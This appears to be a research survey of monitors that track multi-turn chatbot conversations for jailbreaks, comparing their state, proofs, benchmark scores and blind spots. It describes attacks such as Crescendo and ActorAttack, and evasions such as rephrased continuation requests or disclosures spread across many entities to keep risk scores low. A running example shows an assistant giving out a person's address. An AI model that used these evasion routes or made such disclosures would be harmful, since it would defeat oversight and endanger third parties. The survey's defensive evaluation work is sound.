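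Before SpecGuard reports an alarm, it reruns the rule on this record and rejects the alarm if it can't reproduce it. Li and colleagues tested this on 5,000 random traces. The monitor raised alarms on 995 of them and produced 1,652 witnesses, all of which passed. The test confirms that the witnesses match the monitor's decisions. Because the traces were random combinations of propositions, it doesn't show whether the propositions match what people wrote.

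A reviewer can do that by comparing each proposition with the stored passage. The reviewer can also use the record to find missing facts. In the example, it contains nothing about an identity check because SpecGuard has no proposition for one. If the account holder had come to the phone and passed the check in turn 5, rule 9 could still have raised an alarm in turn 6. The 15 propositions in the general list cover many kinds of harm, but the phone company would have to add its own.

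### Where the long memory is

The automata themselves store little. Until its rule is violated, a cross-turn automaton is in "pending" exactly when the last turn satisfied the first half of that rule, and a single-turn automaton stores nothing. Rules 5 and 6 have the same first half, so before any violation the ten automata together hold only five bits, all about the previous turn.

Anything older reaches the rules only through the grounding step, mainly through the two history propositions. To set them, SpecGuard keeps a record of harmful objectives that includes their risk categories, the turns they came from and whether they are still active. This record is the monitor's real long-term dialogue state. If the grounding step drops an objective too early, rule 9 misses a later disclosure. If it keeps the objective too long, a harmless request to continue with something else may raise an alarm.

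Li and colleagues chose this design so that every rule needs only the operators "eventually" and "next". A temporal formula could also carry the objective forward. Let *h* mean that the user states a harmful objective and *e* that the objective ends. The past-time formula (¬e) S h then means "the objective has not ended since the user stated it", and checking it takes one bit of memory, like the rule about switching accounts.

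The grounding step would still have to recognise *h* and *e* in the text, but a written formula would determine how long the objective lasts. An auditor could then read and change that part of the state without studying the matchers.

SpecGuard never revises the propositions of an earlier turn, so a message that looked harmless in turn 2 still looks harmless in the trace even if turn 8 reveals its purpose. The grounding step can correct for this only by setting a history proposition in turn 8 or later.

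### What SpecGuard scored

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations with 48,933 turns, using the same rules and settings throughout. They used other datasets to write and check the matchers, which they froze before the evaluation. In SafeDialBench, which is in Chinese and English, a conversation counts as harmful if the assistant gives an unsafe reply. In SafeMTData, a complete attack attempt counts as harmful even if the assistant refuses at the end.

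| | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,602 | 3,639 | 2,834 |
| Recall | 98.4% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| False positive rate | 2.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| F1, all ten rules | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| F1, single-turn rules only | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| F1, cross-turn rules only | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| F1, best of four other guard models | 0.759 | 0.652 | 0.717 |

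These are very good results for a program made of fixed patterns, but more than half the conversations in each dataset are harmful, which favours a high F1. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the English error rates stayed the same, SpecGuard would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every true alarm.

The other guard models were ShieldGemma, WildGuard, BingoGuard and GuardReasoner, which have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues gave them one turn at a time, as developers normally do, and counted a conversation as flagged if the model flagged any turn. SpecGuard beat all four of these small stateless monitors, but the comparison doesn't test how well they would do with the whole conversation, so it can't show that temporal rules beat a model that rereads every turn.

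Part of the gap also comes from the models' alarm thresholds. On the English conversations, ShieldGemma had an F1 of 0.173 but an AUROC of 0.901, compared with an AUROC of 0.943 for SpecGuard. ShieldGemma therefore ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones fairly well but flagged very few of the harmful ones. Li and colleagues used the models' standard settings, and a lower threshold would probably have raised ShieldGemma's F1 considerably. SpecGuard's rules give only a yes or no, so to compute its AUROC, the researchers calculated the share of each rule's conditions that a conversation met and used the highest share as its score.

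SafeDream, which accumulates a learned safety estimate over the turns, is a closer competitor. On SafeDialBench, its F1 was 0.901, compared with 0.962 for SpecGuard (averaged over both languages). On SafeMTData, SafeDream scored 0.904 and SpecGuard 0.939. Li and colleagues copied SafeDream's figures from the SafeDream paper, which used a different test procedure, so these differences of a few points aren't strong evidence for either system.

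The comparison between sets of rules is more informative because both sets ran on the same traces. Adding the six cross-turn rules to the four single-turn rules caught 25 more harmful conversations in Chinese, 172 in English and 184 in SafeMTData, with 1, 14 and 5 more false positives. Recall rose by about 1, 9 and 11 percentage points. The gain is substantial in English and SafeMTData, where the single-turn rules left more room for improvement, and it added few false alarms.

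This experiment measures the value of the cross-turn rules but not of memory as a whole, because Rule 2, which is in the single-turn group, uses the "active harmful context" proposition, and that can depend on earlier turns. A monitor with no memory could not use that proposition, and Li and colleagues don't report how such a monitor would score.

The conversations were also short, averaging about five turns. SpecGuard's F1 was slightly higher for conversations of five or more turns than for those with three or four, so a few extra turns don't seem to hurt its performance. But these conversations are too short to test whether the grounding step can keep track of an objective over fifty turns.

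SpecGuard processed the 17,913 English turns in 246.8 seconds on an Apple M4 processor, or 13.8 milliseconds per turn. Four processes ran in parallel, so a single turn took one process roughly 55 milliseconds, including the text matching, the rules and the witnesses. By comparison, a large language model can take seconds to extract a booking state.

### What the proof covers

Li and colleagues prove that each automaton implements its rule exactly. For any rule φ, its automaton M, and any finite trace w,

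$$w\models\varphi\iff M_\varphi\text{ accepts }w.$$

The proof is by induction on the length of the trace, for each of the two kinds of automaton. A single-turn automaton enters "alarm" at the first turn that meets its condition and never leaves. A cross-turn automaton enters "pending" when a turn satisfies the first half of the rule, and "alarm" only if the next turn satisfies the second half. In both cases, the automaton is in "alarm" exactly when the forbidden pattern has occurred.

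The live monitor and a later audit are also guaranteed to reach the same verdict on the same conversation, so a company that investigates a complaint will get the same answer as the live system. Every alarm has a witness that passes the replay, and later turns can't cancel a violation. These guarantees assume that the same text always produces the same propositions and that a proposition never depends on future messages. Fixed matchers can satisfy both assumptions.

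The theorem applies only after the text matchers have turned the conversation into propositions, and Li and colleagues state that it neither assumes nor proves that the matchers are right. Their F1 scores include matching errors, but they report no accuracy for individual propositions, so it is hard to tell whether a missed attack came from a missing rule or a matching error.

In the phone company example, rule 9 depends on five correct readings: the established objective in turn 5, and the request to continue, the substantive content, the targeted content and the absence of a refusal in turn 6. If SpecGuard got each one right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). The theorem would still hold even when a reading was wrong. Because the ten rules overlap, another rule may catch some of the conversations that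 rule 9 misses.

The overlap doesn't protect against every error, because all ten rules require the final reply to contain substantive content and no effective refusal. If the matchers mistake an apology followed by real help for an effective refusal, none of the rules can raise an alarm on that turn. The accuracy of these two propositions therefore matters more than the accuracy of most others, and developers would benefit from measuring it separately.

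Rules can also use probabilities instead of yes-or-no facts, as in PL-Guard, another system from 2026, which uses probabilistic logic. Suppose a grounding step is 90 percent sure of the established objective, 80 percent sure of the request to continue and 70 percent sure that the reply satisfies Q. If these judgements are independent, the pattern in rule 9 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. A yes-or-no monitor with a cut-off of 75 percent would set the third fact to false and not flag the pattern. The probabilistic version preserves the uncertainty, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities, which theorems about the logic cannot provide.

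### Past-time rules and who writes them

*Temporal Guardrails for LLM Conversations* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called TemporalGuard. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), it uses past-time temporal logic to enforce constraints on the conversation up to the moment of the check. Past-time operators can refer to events any number of turns back, so this kind of logic can handle the one-turn detour that defeats rule 7. It can also directly express the phone company's rule that every disclosure needs an earlier identity check.

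TemporalGuard also addresses how to obtain temporal formulas from natural language. A customer-service manager may know what the assistant must not do but not how to write that rule in temporal logic. If a language model translates the rule incorrectly, even a monitor that works correctly will enforce the wrong rule.

Nikolaou and colleagues measured this problem for AI agents that use tools. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks an agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out, which a chat monitor can't do because nobody knows the user's next message. It uses computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can describe several possible futures. In one experiment, the researchers asked language models to write formulas for 97 tasks, such as banking and office work, and counted the tasks for which every formula was valid and used only known terms. GPT-4.1 nano succeeded on 12 tasks and Claude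 Haiku 4.5 on 96.

They then restricted the model to filling in fixed templates such as "b only after a", which ordinary code turned into formulas. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all 182 resulting formulas were valid. But the model identified exactly the right set of required actions for only 85 of the 97 tasks, or 88 percent. Three more tasks counted as correct when the researchers allowed for actions the user had requested only conditionally. The templates eliminated invalid formulas but couldn't ensure that a valid formula meant what the user wanted. Newer models would probably do better on both counts.

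### Language models as the grounding step

The main alternative to fixed matchers is to have a language model decide which propositions are true and use temporal logic to check the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) takes this approach in a system called TRAC. A labeller reads the inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of true propositions. After each turn, the monitor uses formula progression to replace its LTL formula with one that states what still has to happen.

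Alamdari and colleagues found that TRAC detected violations of rules about the order of events better than language models that judged the complete record by themselves. Even small labelling models combined with the logic matched or exceeded the largest models working alone. In controlled tests, the language models' accuracy fell as events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. Formula progression doesn't have this problem, because its state doesn't depend on how long ago an event happened.

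This is good evidence for dividing the work when the events are easy to recognise and their order is hard to follow. One of the paper's examples is a rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid, whether at once or months later. In many harmful conversations, the order is simple, such as "refusal, then assistance", but it may be hard to decide whether a vague reply counts as assistance, and the logic can't help with that decision. A labelling model also has to process text at every turn, and different runs may give different labels unless the developer fixes its settings.

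TRAC can also act before a violation. One component estimates the risk that the agent will break a rule later, for instance by sampling possible continuations, and another changes the agent's input or replaces its output if the risk is high. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, this significantly reduced violations by AI agents while largely preserving their task performance. SpecGuard, by contrast, acts only when a draft completes a forbidden pattern.

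He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, also combine a language model with a symbolic program, but their state is a map of claims instead of a list of propositions. The language model sorts each statement into one or more of eight operations:

- observe
- hypothesize
- support
- undermine
- revise
- expand awareness (introduce something the speakers had not considered)
- resolve
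- question

The program then records which earlier claims each new claim rests on, and labels every claim as active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

Checking a reply starts with matching it to the claim it expresses in the map. The program then follows the links from that claim to everything it depends on, and accepts the reply only if every claim along the way is active or resolved. In the phone company conversation, "the caller may have the address" might depend on "the caller is verified", which depends on "a colleague verified the caller". If the company's records then show that no colleague did, the last claim becomes abandoned and the program rejects the reply.

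Without that correction, the program may accept the disclosure. If the language model records the caller's statement as an ordinary observation, the statement counts as active and is enough to support the disclosure. The method checks whether a reply rests on what the speakers have put forward and not withdrawn, not whether the reply is true or safe. He and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the record of the conversation, but a caller could obtain the disclosure by lying, without altering the record.

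Unlike SpecGuard's automata, the map grows with the conversation, and checking a reply takes time proportional to the map's size. Finding everything that depends on a withdrawn claim still took less than half a microsecond in a conversation of 2,000 turns. He et al. prove that the program finds exactly the dependents recorded in the map. In a test with correct maps, it found the right dependents in all 64 scenarios, while a search for direct dependents alone was right in 13.

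They tested the complete system on question answering, not on attacks. On long conversations from the BEAM benchmark, it scored 0.249 on questions whose evidence had later changed, compared with 0.202 for a system that only retrieved relevant passages. When the evidence had not changed, the scores were almost equal (0.347 and 0.353). Explicit state thus seems to help mainly when later statements change or retract earlier ones, which is also when a safety monitor most needs an accurate record of what still holds.

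He and colleagues also measured how well language models build the map, which the proofs don't cover. On a benchmark of scripted edits, GPT-4o recorded the removal of a relevant premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. A 13-turn conversation between engineers looking for a software fault was much harder. Given definitions of the operations and a summary of the current map, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 63 percent of the turns entirely correctly, GPT-4o 52 percent and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 29 percent.

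The figures were 30, 50 and 0 percent on the four turns that changed a claim's status or introduced something new. This is a strict measure on a single conversation, and all three models are old by late-2026 standards. Even so, errors were most frequent on the turns that changed the map most.

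## Conversation state as numbers: designed risk scores and learned vectors

Temporal rules need yes-or-no facts, but some warning signs vary by degree. A conversation can move slightly or far from its opening topic, and an assistant can reveal one fact about a person or a complete profile. Several monitors therefore keep numbers as their dialogue state. In some monitors, a developer decides what each number measures, while in others a neural network learns the numbers from example conversations without anyone assigning them a meaning.

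### Drift, disclosures and refusals

Mishra and colleagues designed three scores. The first measures drift from the opening topic. It uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model encodes the user's stated purpose as e₀ and a summary of the conversation at turn t as eₜ. The drift is the cosine distance between the two:

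$$S_1(t)=1-\frac{e_0\cdot e_t}{\lVert e_0\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The second score measures how much the assistant has disclosed. After each reply, a program looks for people, organisations and places and adds them to a graph, along with the facts the assistant has revealed about them. Each kind of entity has a fixed list of attributes. For a person, these are name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. An attribute has a weight of 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. Let wₖ be the total weight of the attributes disclosed so far about entity k, aₖ the share of its attributes disclosed, and Wₖ the weight of its complete list. The score is

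$$S_2(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,a_k^2}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Because of the square, a nearly complete profile counts for much more than a few scattered facts.

In turn 6 of the phone company conversation, the assistant gives out the partner's address. Suppose the partner is the only person in the graph, and the company treats location as restricted, schedule and contact details as confidential, employer as internal, and name and role as public. The complete list then has a total weight of 0.95. The table shows the score for the address alone and for further disclosures the assistant might have made.

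| Disclosed about the partner | Weight | Share of attributes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.35 | 1/6 | 0.01 |
| Location, employer | 0.45 | 2/6 | 0.05 |
| Location, employer, schedule | 0.65 | 3/6 | 0.17 |
| Location, employer, schedule, contact details | 0.85 | 4/6 | 0.40 |
| All six attributes | 0.95 | 6/6 | 1.00 |

The actual breach scores 0.01 because the score is designed to measure accumulation and the assistant revealed only one fact, though that fact was the dangerous one. Even location, employer and schedule together, which can be enough to find someone, score below the default warning level of 0.20.

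The score can also fall when the assistant discloses more, if the denominator covers only the people mentioned so far, because each new person makes the denominator larger. Suppose the score has reached 0.40 and the assistant then names a second person. The denominator doubles to 1.90, and the score falls to 0.20. This contradicts Mishra and colleagues' claim that the score can't fall while every turn discloses something new, though they do mention that an attacker could spread disclosures over many entities to keep the score low.

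The third score measures whether the assistant is refusing less often. Let qᵢ be 1 if the reply in turn i refuses or hedges, and 0 otherwise. The program fits a straight line to the recent values and reverses the sign of its slope:

$$S_3(t)=-\,\text{slope}(q_{t-w},\dots,q_t).$$

A positive score means that refusals are becoming rarer. The score depends on the window, w. In the phone company conversation, the assistant asks for verification in turn 3 and refuses in turn 4, so the values over the default window of six turns are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The best-fitting line through them is flat, and the score is 0. Over the last four turns alone, the values are 1, 1, 0, 0, the slope is −0.4 and the score is 0.4, which is above the default warning level of 0.35. The six-turn score stays below that level even though the assistant gave in, because the two harmless turns at the start flatten the line.

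A weighted sum combines the scores:

$$R(t)=0.35\cdot\frac{S_1}{2}+0.45\cdot S_2+0.20\cdot\sigma(\kappa S_3),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and κ sets how steeply it rises. If the drift at turn 6 is 0.4, the sum is 0.07 + 0.005 + 0.10, or about 0.17. The default warning level is 0.45. The one-bit rule that every disclosure needs an earlier identity check catches this breach without difficulty, so designed scores are more useful where nobody could write such a rule in advance.

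### Results on the first benchmark

Mishra and colleagues tested the scores on CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 synthetic eight-turn sessions that a program assembled from templates. Half of the sessions are harmful, with 200 each for split requests, gradual escalation and accumulated disclosures. The other half are harmless counterparts on the same topics. Because all the sessions are the same length, counting messages works no better than guessing, unlike on CoSafe. The researchers used 720 sessions for training, 240 for choosing alarm thresholds and 240 for the final test.

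The table gives the AUROC of the weighted sum, CRA-Net (a small recurrent neural network), and GPT-4o-mini reading the full transcript.

| Monitor | All sessions | Split requests | Escalation | Accumulated disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| Weighted sum without drift | 0.672 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Weighted sum without disclosures | 0.629 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
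| Weighted sum without refusal slope | 0.598 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| Drift alone | 0.553 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Overall, the weighted sum does little better than guessing. At a threshold chosen to catch 90 percent of harmful sessions, it flags two-thirds of the harmless ones, while CRA-Net flags 0.8 percent. Yet the weighted sum is almost perfect on two of the three types. Its overall figure is lower than the average of the three types, 0.715, because it also compares harmful sessions of one type with harmless sessions of another, and a score that is high for one type may be ordinary for another.

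An AUROC of 0.159 on accumulated disclosures means that the weighted sum usually ranks the harmless twin above the harmful session. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the program that finds names. It easily recognises names and places in the harmless twins, which are about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, but it often misses the invented people in the harmful sessions. The disclosure graph would then record more facts in the harmless sessions.

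The paper's own results suggest that drift is the main cause. Removing the disclosure score lowers the AUROC to zero, so the disclosure score was helping. Removing drift raises the AUROC to 0.678, and drift alone ranks every harmful session below every harmless one. This is probably because someone collecting facts about one person stays on topic, while a harmless conversation about a famous scientist changes topic more. Missed names may still explain why the disclosure score doesn't do better than 0.678.

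The refusal slope made no difference to any of these figures, even on gradual escalation, the type it was meant for, where drift alone separated the sessions perfectly. The slope also relied on a poor detector, which looks for refusal and hedging phrases. On 200 turns, the detector's labels agreed with those of the guard model Llama Guard 3 only 11.5 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was zero. Kappa would be zero if, for instance, one of the two gave every turn the same label. Llama Guard 3 judges whether text is unsafe, not whether the assistant refused, so the comparison doesn't measure the detector's error rate. But it gives no reason to trust the detector either, and Mishra and colleagues kept the detector only so that others could reproduce their results.

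### What the recurrent network adds

At each turn, CRA-Net receives eight numbers: the three scores, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly disclosed entities, a probability of refusal and a risk score from an ordinary turn-level filter. It combines them with its memory of earlier turns and outputs the probability that the session is harmful. During training, each turn takes the label of its session, and later turns are weighted more heavily because the evidence should be clearer by then.

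The network can learn combinations that a weighted sum can't express. For instance, low drift may be reassuring in most sessions but suspicious when disclosures about one person keep rising. This ability probably explains much of the improvement on accumulated disclosures.

The figure of 0.993 still calls for caution because the sessions are repetitive. Their 9,600 user messages contain only 1,197 different texts, and one text appears 200 times. The network's input is numbers rather than words, but the same sentence produces similar numbers wherever it appears. Mishra and colleagues also trained the network on two types of harm and tested it on the third. The AUROC on the held-out type was 1.000 for escalation, 0.447 for split requests and 0.000 for accumulated disclosures. CRA-Net had therefore learned the types of harm in its training data rather than a general pattern of growing risk.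 Its overall AUROC also fell when a language model paraphrased the templates.

Updating the network takes a fraction of a millisecond, but computing its inputs takes much longer. In the reference program, computing the three scores took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session and 1,743 milliseconds per turn in a 128-turn session, because the program recalculated them from the whole conversation each time. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read a full eight-turn transcript. Recalculating the scores this way loses the main practical advantage of keeping a state, though a better program could update the graph and the refusal window incrementally.

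### DeepContext: a vector that follows the user

CRA-Net's memory is hard to interpret, but its inputs have names. DeepContext, which Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, developed at the security company Highflame, drops the named inputs as well. A fine-tuned language encoder turns each user message into a vector eₜ, giving more weight to words that are relevant to attacks. A gated recurrent unit, a standard kind of recurrent network, then updates the hidden state hₜ:

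$$\tilde h_t=\tanh\big(We_t+U(r_t\odot h_{t-1})+b\big),\qquad h_t=h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\big(\tilde h_t-h_{t-1}\big).$$

Here W, U and b are learned, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network computes the gates rₜ and zₜ, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the new message and the old state. The reset gate rₜ controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed new values, and the update gate zₜ controls how far the state moves towards them. If the update gate for one entry is 0.1 on each of the next ten turns, 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) of its old value carries over directly. After forty such turns, 1.5 percent does. The network can keep an entry for longer by holding its gate near zero, but it has to learn which entries to keep, whereas a bit that records an identity check doesn't fade.

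A classifier then takes the hidden state and the vector for the latest message as inputs. Because it receives the latest message's vector directly, it can catch an openly harmful request even if the earlier conversation was harmless.

The training data consisted of 437,058 conversations and single messages, about a fifth of them malicious. The data included travel bookings from MultiWOZ. Albrethsen and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data to keep the network from overfitting to the phrasing of past attacks.

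On a test set of 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.84 (recall 0.83, precision 0.86). The next best monitors, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, reached 0.67. These figures imply that DeepContext raised about 28 false alarms on the 800 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of roughly 3.5 percent. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, it would raise over 400 false alarms for every true one.

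The comparison favours DeepContext in two ways. Some of the test conversations came from the same datasets as its training data, although the conversations themselves were different. The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns compared with four, and a recurrent network can learn to use length as a clue. Because the comparison is with other companies' monitors, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from memory and how much from a well-trained encoder. The encoder is strong by itself, since the same system scored an F1 of 0.98 on a benchmark of single messages, where memory doesn't help.

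DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a GPU and 474 on a CPU. Its hidden state has 2,048 entries regardless of the conversation's length. But the encoder reads only the user's messages, so the state has no direct record of what the assistant did. In the phone company conversation, the vector after turn 4 would be the same whether the assistant had refused or read out the address.

### Learning the boundary of a safe region

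DeepContext estimates whether a conversation is harmful now. Engineers who design robots and vehicles often need a stronger condition. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, five metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a smaller set of states from which the system can always stay safe. A barrier function is a formula that is negative inside this set and zero or positive outside it.

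Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply this idea to conversations. Their state xₜ is a vector of 768 numbers. One network, f, updates it from the embedding uₜ of the user's latest message, so that xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ). A second network predicts the embedding of the chatbot's reply. A third predicts how harmful that reply will be on a scale with five levels, some of which count as safe. From these predictions, the monitor computes

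$$h(x_{t-1},u_t)=P(\text{unsafe})-\max_{y\ \text{safe}}P(y).$$

If the predicted probability of an unsafe reply is 0.2 and the most likely safe level has a probability of 0.5, h is −0.3. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.25, h is 0.35.

The barrier function considers every message the user might send next. Let 𝒰ₜ be the set of reasonable messages at turn t, and η a safety margin. Then

$$\varphi_t(x)=\max_{u\in\mathcal U_t}h(x,u)+\eta.$$

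If φₜ(xₜ₋₁) is negative, no message in the set should produce an unsafe reply at turn t. The conversation must also stay in the safe region whatever the user sends, so the full barrier condition has two parts:

$$\varphi_t(x_{t-1})<0\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{u\in\mathcal U_t}\varphi_{t+1}\big(f(x_{t-1},u)\big)<0\quad\text{for every turn }t.$$

Hu and colleagues prove that a chatbot that meets this condition is invariantly safe. They define this to mean that if all its replies so far lie in the safe region, its next reply will too, whichever message in the set it receives. At run time, the monitor checks only the message it receives and blocks it if h(xₜ₋₁, uₜ) + η is zero or more.

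To train the networks, the researchers ran three published attack methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo and had GPT-4o rate the harm of every reply. They first trained the networks to follow the conversation by predicting the embedding of each reply, then trained the harm predictor with two extra penalties. The first pushes the predictor's output for the current message below the safety margin when it expects a safe reply. The second applies in all but the last three turns of each attack and penalises the predictor if the next message looks dangerous. Both penalties helped. Without the second, ActorAttack's success rate against Llama-3-8B rose from 12.0 to 24.5 percent.

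The table shows the share of successful attacks without and with the filter, at a margin of η = 0.001. ActorAttack approaches a harmful topic through related people and things, while Crescendo escalates gradually from harmless questions. MT-Bench rates helpfulness in conversation from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 9.35 → 8.77 |
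| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% | 9.22 → 8.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% | 9.14 → 8.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% → 4.0% | 45.0% → 18.0% | 40.5% → 15.0% | 7.96 → 7.42 |

The filter transferred well to chatbots that were not used in its training, but all of them are now old models, and the tests used the same three attack methods that had produced the training data.

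The small safety margin also sharply lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model scored 66.0 percent without the filter, 64.5 percent with a margin of zero and 46.7 percent with a margin of 0.001. If the drop came from blocked questions, the predictor's output lay within 0.001 of the boundary for roughly 18 percent of the test. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to general-knowledge questions that come without context and are unlike the training data. A boundary this sensitive would be hard to set in practice.

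Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested the barrier filter independently in *TRACE*, although they were comparing it with their own defence. Seven attack methods succeeded against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B 74.9 percent of the time on average. The filter was one of six existing defences in the comparison, and the best of the six still let 31.4 percent of attacks succeed, so the filter's average was at least that high.

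### What "invariant safety" assumes

The safety proof is about the learned model of the conversation, and it applies to a real chatbot only under strong assumptions. Crescendo's 26 percent success rate against GPT-4o therefore doesn't contradict it.

The networks have to predict the chatbot correctly. The state depends only on the user's messages, so it reflects the chatbot's expected replies rather than its actual ones. Hu and colleagues assume that the embeddings and states stay the same when the chatbot answers the same messages again, although chatbots vary their answers. If the phone company's assistant refuses in one run of turn 4 and complies in another, the state is the same in both runs.

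The harm predictor must also be accurate. If it rates a dangerous message as safe, the barrier condition can hold while the chatbot gives a harmful reply.

The hardest requirement to meet is the set of possible messages. Nobody can list every reasonable thing a user might say next, so the monitor can't compute the maximum in the barrier condition. Hu and colleagues instead assume that an attacker always sends the worst possible message, judged by its predicted effect on both the current turn and the next. Under that assumption, the message that arrives gives the maximum, so the monitor only has to check that message.

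This assumption is unrealistic for an attacker trying to avoid the filter, because they would look for a wording with a low value of h that still gets a harmful reply. In the phone company example, the filter might block "give me my partner's address" but pass "please go ahead with what we discussed". If it does, the theorem offers no protection, because the message that arrived wasn't the one with the highest predicted harm. Invariant safety is therefore best understood as a training objective that makes the filter look one turn ahead. Hu and colleagues note that guarantees remain difficult for systems whose states exist only inside a neural network.

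### SafeDream: a running total and imagined futures

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, also look ahead, but they start from the internal activity of a language model. At each turn, their system records 3,584 numbers from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B as it reads the conversation so far, and reduces them to 69. Five of these measure activity along fixed directions that earlier research linked to refusal, and training determines the other 64. A small network turns the 69 numbers into a risk score. The system then converts the score to log-odds Λₜ, subtracts κ, the average for harmless conversations, and keeps a running total:

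$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\Lambda_t-\kappa).$$

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Because the total can't go below zero, a user can't build up credit through good behaviour, as they could in the sequential test for port scans. Suppose each harmless turn contributes −2, each suspicious turn contributes 1.5 and the threshold is 4. After ten harmless turns, an ordinary sum would be −20, but this total is still 0, so three suspicious turns in a row would raise an alarm.

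When the total is close to the threshold, SafeDream simulates three more turns, eight times with user messages from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. It raises an early alarm if the attacks would increase the risk much more than the harmless messages. On three datasets, Yan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.915, a false positive rate of 6.6 to 8.0 percent, and alarms an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chatbot's first harmful reply. On the largest dataset, removing the simulation cut this lead from 1.11 to 0.53 turns. Simulating only attacks raised the false positive rate from 7.9 to 25.6 percent, since many harmless conversations would also become risky if an attacker took over. Removing the five fixed directions reduced accuracy most, with F1 falling from 0.891 to 0.740. But GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, so the system may have learned partly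 to recognise GPT-4o's style. SafeDream also adds little computation only if the chatbot is the same Qwen model, which has to read the conversation anyway. To monitor another chatbot, the operator would also have to run Qwen over the whole conversation.

### THRD: a readable score from three judgements

THRD needs no training. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, prompt a language model to make three separate judgements. It rates the user's current message from 1 to 5, decides whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, and, in some turns, decides whether the assistant's reply may help someone do harm. If R is the rating and H combines the other two judgements from the previous turn, the risk score is

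$$F=R+\Big(1-\frac{R-1}{4}\Big)H.$$

The history counts in full when a message is rated 1 and adds nothing when it is rated 5, since that message is alarming enough on its own. Suppose the phone company's caller asks the assistant to continue, and the message is rated 2. Without warning signs from earlier turns, the score is 2.0 and the assistant answers normally. If the earlier judgements give H = 2.4, the score is 3.8, above the refusal threshold of 3.5. Scores between 2.0 and 3.5 lead to a more cautious answer, and a score that rises over three turns gets an extra penalty.

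Against two strong attack methods, THRD reduced the success rate from 73–100 percent to 0.2–4.0 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, rose by only 2.8 percentage points on each model. That test uses single messages, so it doesn't measure how a false alarm affects a whole conversation, where THRD refuses everything after its first refusal. Removing the judgement about the history raised the success rate of one attack on Llama from 1.6 to 26.1 percent. Shuffling the earlier turns raised the other attack's success rate on Llama only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, so for these attacks, what the user had said mattered more than the order. The system takes about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama, mostly because it rereads the whole history to judge it. It also checks each reply only after sending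 it. If the caller's request in turn 6 gets through, the system has already given out the address when the third judgement raises the score for turn 7.

### What a reviewer can read

Suppose each system flags the phone company conversation and a reviewer wants to know why. What the reviewer can find out varies widely.

| System | What it keeps between turns | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
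| Designed scores | Opening topic, graph of disclosures, recent refusals | Which facts the assistant disclosed, and when it refused |
| CRA-Net | Learned vector | The named inputs at each turn, but not the memory |
| DeepContext | Learned vector with 2,048 entries | Only the risk score |
| Barrier filter | Learned vector with 768 entries | The predicted harm of the latest message |
| SafeDream | A 69-number vector for each turn and a running total | When the risk rose, and activity along five directions linked to refusal |
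| THRD | Earlier judgements, risk scores and the transcript | Each judgement and how it changed the score |

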